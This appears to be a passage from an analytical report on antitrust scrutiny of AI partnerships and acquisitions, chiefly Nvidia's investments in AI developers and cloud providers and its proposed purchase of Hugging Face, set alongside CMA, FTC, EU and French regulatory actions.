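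In November 2024, the CMA did decide whether Google had influence over Anthropic. It found none, because Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA focused on the computing and distribution agreements being non-exclusive. This is an important difference from Microsoft's original deal with OpenAI. A developer with two large cloud providers can use each as leverage in negotiations with the other, so Google's presence may have limited Amazon's influence, and vice versa.

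The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had used its power to demand documents from these companies, and in January 2025 its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud providers had obtained substantial equity and, in some cases, rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, which returned that money to the investor as revenue. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, and give the cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that others could not obtain.

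These concerns closely match the Autorité's, but the FTC staff had seen the contracts, so their report is better evidence that investors had the means to cause the harms the Autorité described. The report did not find that any company had broken the law, and it did not measure effects on prices or innovation.

Amazon and Google later invested more in Anthropic. Amazon announced another $4 billion in November 2024, bringing its total to $8 billion. Court filings reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not go above 15%, and still had no voting rights or board seats. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure. The deal would give Microsoft a stake in a rival to OpenAI much stronger than Mistral, and Anthropic a third big cloud provider as both investor and supplier.

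### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, the developer of a chatbot called Pi, without buying the company. It also made agreements covering financing and the use of Inflection's intellectual property. Two of Inflection's co-founders went on to lead the new Microsoft AI division.

Besides merger control, the Autorité de la concurrence saw other possible ways to challenge one company's hiring of another's team. An authority could treat it as an attempt by a dominant company to exclude a competitor. A French company that lost its team could also sue for unfair competition if the recruitment was unfair and disrupted its business.

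The British competition authority, the CMA, classed the deal as a merger. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the CMA said that Microsoft had "acquired the collective know-how" of Inflection by hiring its core team. Unlike with the other partnerships, an authority went on to assess whether the deal would harm competition. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition between the two companies.

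Seven EU member states asked the Commission to review the deal. They withdrew their requests after the *Illumina/Grail* judgment, and the Commission took no decision. Vestager still maintained that such agreements could amount to a merger under EU law.

The case then went back to the Bundeskartellamt, which called the deal a de facto takeover in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) and valued what Microsoft had paid at over €400 million. That met Germany's deal-value threshold, but Pi had too few users in Germany for the authority to review the deal. Inflection was a two-year-old start-up, so the French revenue threshold, then €50 million, would almost certainly have ruled out a review by the Autorité too.

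## Nvidia's investments in AI companies

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use to train their models, and it owns shares in many of those developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to the start-ups they fund, but much of it comes from chips they bought from Nvidia. A start-up that raises money from Nvidia will therefore probably spend some of it on Nvidia's products, whichever cloud it uses.

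In its 2024 opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence wrote that Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position" in the components needed to train foundation models. The opinion does not define the market or measure shares of it, so this is an impression rather than a legal finding. But respondents described few alternatives to Nvidia. Its H100 chip cost €30,000 to €40,000, and demand had exceeded supply since 2023. Most developers also relied on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which works only with Nvidia chips. AMD, its main rival in graphics processors, had similar software, but hardly anyone seemed to use it.

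If Nvidia is dominant, an authority can apply the ban on abuse of dominance to how Nvidia treats the companies it funds. The ban would be harder to apply to one of several large cloud providers.

### What Nvidia held in 2024

The opinion maps large technology companies' investments as of May 2024. By then, Nvidia had invested in Mistral AI, Inflection, Deci, Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, among others. The map is based on public information, so it may omit undisclosed stakes. Nvidia often invested alongside other large companies. It joined Microsoft in Inflection's June 2023 round, and Amazon and Google in Hugging Face's $235 million round that August.

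Nvidia also trains its own models, including the Nemotron-4 range it released in June 2024, so it competes to some extent with the developers it funds. However, it has a reason to want many of them to succeed, because its main business is selling the chips they all need. Microsoft has more to gain from the success of one particular developer.

General-purpose cloud providers were concerned about Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI. CoreWeave called itself Nvidia's "elite" partner, and its investors valued it at $19 billion in May 2024. France Digitale argued that a preferred partnership with Nvidia let specialised providers like CoreWeave offer access to Nvidia's chips at rates "80% more cost-effective" than those of general clouds. It feared unfair price competition, especially for mid-sized providers with less money than Amazon, Google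 or Microsoft.

France Digitale represents start-ups and their investors, so it has an interest in this claim, and the authority repeats the figure in its opinion without testing it. The figure could mean that specialised clouds are 80% cheaper, so that computing time costing €10 on a general cloud would cost €2, or that they provide 80% more computing for the same money, which would make the price about €5.60. A specialised provider might also charge less because it offers fewer services or accepts low margins while it grows, so a low price does not prove that Nvidia favours it.

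The Autorité also worried that a few big digital companies could end up controlling computing power. CoreWeave competes with three of them, so Nvidia's support for CoreWeave could reduce that risk, but it could also harm smaller general-purpose cloud providers.

### How a supplier's stake in its customers could distort competition

The opinion's example of a stake between a supplier and a customer is a customer that invests in its supplier. Nvidia instead supplies the companies it invests in, which creates different incentives.

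Suppose a chip supplier owns 10% of one cloud provider and none of its rival. The supplier has 1,000 chips left, and both companies offer €30,000 for each. Whichever company gets the chips will make a profit of €5,000 per chip. If the supplier sells to the company it partly owns, its share of that profit is €500 per chip, so it prefers that company when the offers are equal. The rival can still get the chips by offering €501 more for each, which would add less than 2% to its cost.

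The stake matters more in a shortage if the supplier keeps its prices fixed and decides who has to wait. The rival then cannot pay more to get chips sooner. While it waits, it may lose customers to the provider that already has the chips, which would make the supplier's stake in that provider more valuable.

A supplier could also use investments to support demand for its products. For example, it might pay €100 million for new shares in a start-up, which then spends €80 million of the money on the supplier's chips. If those chips cost €20 million to make, the supplier recovers €60 million of its investment and still owns the shares. A competing chipmaker would have to make a similar investment or offer a large discount to win the order. The supplier's sales also look €80 million higher, although it provided the money. This only works if the supplier has spare chips, because in a shortage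 it could have sold them to someone else and the investment would not have increased its sales.

Nvidia has done more than buy shares in CoreWeave. In September 2025, it agreed to buy, until April 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. This guarantee makes it less risky for CoreWeave to buy more Nvidia chips. As of August 2026, Nvidia's arrangements to help specialised cloud providers finance chip purchases could expose it to an antitrust lawsuit, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026).

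Nvidia has responded to both concerns. In September 2025 it said that every customer would remain a top priority, whether or not it held a stake in them. In November it told analysts that its investments amounted to about 3% of its revenue for the year to date, and that the companies it funded earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia.

Rivals can also offer shares to win orders. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, as OpenAI installed AMD's chips. Nvidia's investments had not shut AMD out, but AMD had to offer a large stake in itself to compete.

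### From shared funding rounds to $58 billion in nine months

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, so the investment depended on OpenAI using its products. The letter did not oblige either company to go ahead. In February 2026 Nvidia committed $30 billion as part of an OpenAI funding round.

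At that round's valuation, $30 billion bought less than 4% of OpenAI, a stake that has only a modest effect on Nvidia's incentives. With a 4% stake, the supplier in the example would gain €200 a chip by favouring its own investment, down from €500.

Nvidia said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, alongside Microsoft's investment. The computing capacity that Anthropic agreed to buy from Microsoft would run on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic already used chips designed by Amazon and Google, so Nvidia was gaining business from a developer that had alternatives.

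Nvidia also took part in Mistral AI's September 2025 funding round, but the companies did not disclose how much it paid. In January 2026, Nvidia bought another $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave.

Nvidia put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). That was nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, which implies an earlier total of about $5 billion. If Nvidia paid the full $30 billion for its OpenAI shares during the nine months, OpenAI accounted for about half of the $58.1 billion.

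This growth weakens Nvidia's argument that its investments are small, but they still cannot account for most of its sales. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data centre revenue for the third quarter of its 2027 financial year. Its investments averaged about $19 billion a quarter. Even if the companies it invested in had spent all of that on Nvidia's chips, it would equal only about 18% of that revenue. Nvidia's support may have a larger effect if it helps customers borrow money to buy more chips.

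Osmonbekov reports that one analyst described Nvidia as "double exposed" to a slowdown in AI. Nvidia could sell fewer chips, and its shares in the companies that buy them could also lose value.

### Hugging Face: from a stake to a purchase

Hugging Face, a French-American company, runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. It hosted over 700,000 models in June 2024 and more than 3 million by October 2026. Nvidia, Amazon, Google and the chipmakers AMD and Intel all took part in its 2023 funding round, which valued the company at $4.5 billion.

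On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Shareholders would receive $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion would go to shares meant to retain staff, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). In 2024 a respondent to the Autorité's consultation had warned that minority stakes could turn into full acquisitions. Nvidia's purchase is a clear example, although its earlier stake does not explain why it became the buyer, since several of its competitors had also invested in Hugging Face.

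Stan (2026) explains in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Nvidia's rivals also use the platform, and Guyot (2026) writes in *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l’IA ?* that the inquiry concerns the advantages Nvidia could gain over them. Hugging Face publishes software that helps developers run models on different makes of chip. If Nvidia owned the company, it could update this software for its own chips first, and it might also learn early which models or rival chips were becoming popular.

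Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to work with other cloud and chip providers, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because developers can copy their open models to another site if they stop trusting Hugging Face. But moving a whole community would be much harder, and competitors could not rely on the promise as they could on a binding condition. Nvidia also presents Hugging Face as an open alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's, even though it is an investor in OpenAI.

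By 29 October, the Justice Department had not publicly challenged the deal or announced a second request, the demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review. Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

The deal might not require approval in France, because Hugging Face may well earn less there than the €80 million threshold. Germany's deal-value threshold could apply if Hugging Face has substantial activities there.

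### Run:ai, Groq and the wider US investigation

Nvidia agreed in April 2024 to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software lets several users share the same chips. The deal met neither the EU nor the Italian notification thresholds. But Italy's authority can call in a smaller deal within six months of completion if it sees a risk to competition in Italy and the companies meet a revenue test, such as combined worldwide revenue above €5 billion. It used this power and referred the purchase to the European Commission.

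The Commission approved the deal without conditions in December 2024. It considered Nvidia probably dominant in graphics processors for data centres, but found that customers had alternatives to Run:ai's software. Nvidia still went to the EU's General Court in 2025 to challenge the Commission's acceptance of the referral, arguing that it disregarded the *Illumina/Grail* judgment and left companies without legal certainty. If Nvidia is right, the call-in power that the Autorité wants would let France review a small deal itself, but not pass it to the Commission.

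Nvidia's deal with Groq, one of the new AI chip makers that the Autorité listed in 2024, took a different form. In December 2025 Groq granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and Groq's founder and other senior staff moved to Nvidia. Groq remained a separate company. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. That would be a surprisingly high price for a licence that others could also obtain, which suggests that the team was a large part of what Nvidia wanted.

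By September 2026, US justice officials were asking whether the hiring was a disguised purchase, according to LeMagIT's *Antitrust : le rapprochement entre Groq et Nvidia remis en question* (2026). The arrangement resembles Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but Groq was a competitor in the market where Nvidia appears dominant. An authority using the *Towercast* judgment would therefore have a more promising case here than against a cloud provider's minority stake. Nvidia could still point to competition from AMD and the processors Google develops with Broadcom.

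These questions are part of a wider antitrust investigation, which *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) describes as years long. It began under the Biden administration and also covers Nvidia's investments, sales practices and possible pressure on customers, according to *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. Officials are looking at Run:ai and at SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers and which Nvidia bought in 2025. They also want to know whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

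If Nvidia did this, it used scarce chips to gain an advantage in another market, and did not need a stake in the customer to do so. But the account comes from unnamed sources, and an investigation is not proof of wrongdoing.

### The French investigation of Nvidia

The Autorité is also investigating Nvidia's conduct. This case is separate from the 2024 opinion and, unlike the opinion, could lead to a fine. It dates from September 2023, when investigators made an unannounced inspection in the graphics card sector. The Autorité did not name the company it inspected at the time. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigators raided Nvidia's French offices as part of a broader inquiry into cloud computing, and that this inquiry later led to a case about Nvidia itself.

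On 9 July 2026 Umberto Berkani, the Autorité's head of investigations, told reporters, "We are nearing the end of the investigation." He gave no date for a ruling, and one may not come soon. If the investigators believe that Nvidia broke the law, they must send it formal objections and let it reply. The Autorité's board, which is separate from the investigators, then hears both sides and can dismiss the case or impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

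The Autorité had found no infringement as of July 2026, and it does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. It has not said publicly whether the case covers Nvidia's investments. A decision limited to chip sales or CUDA would not affect Nvidia's stakes, but a finding that the company is dominant could help an authority later challenge one of Nvidia's deals under Article 102.
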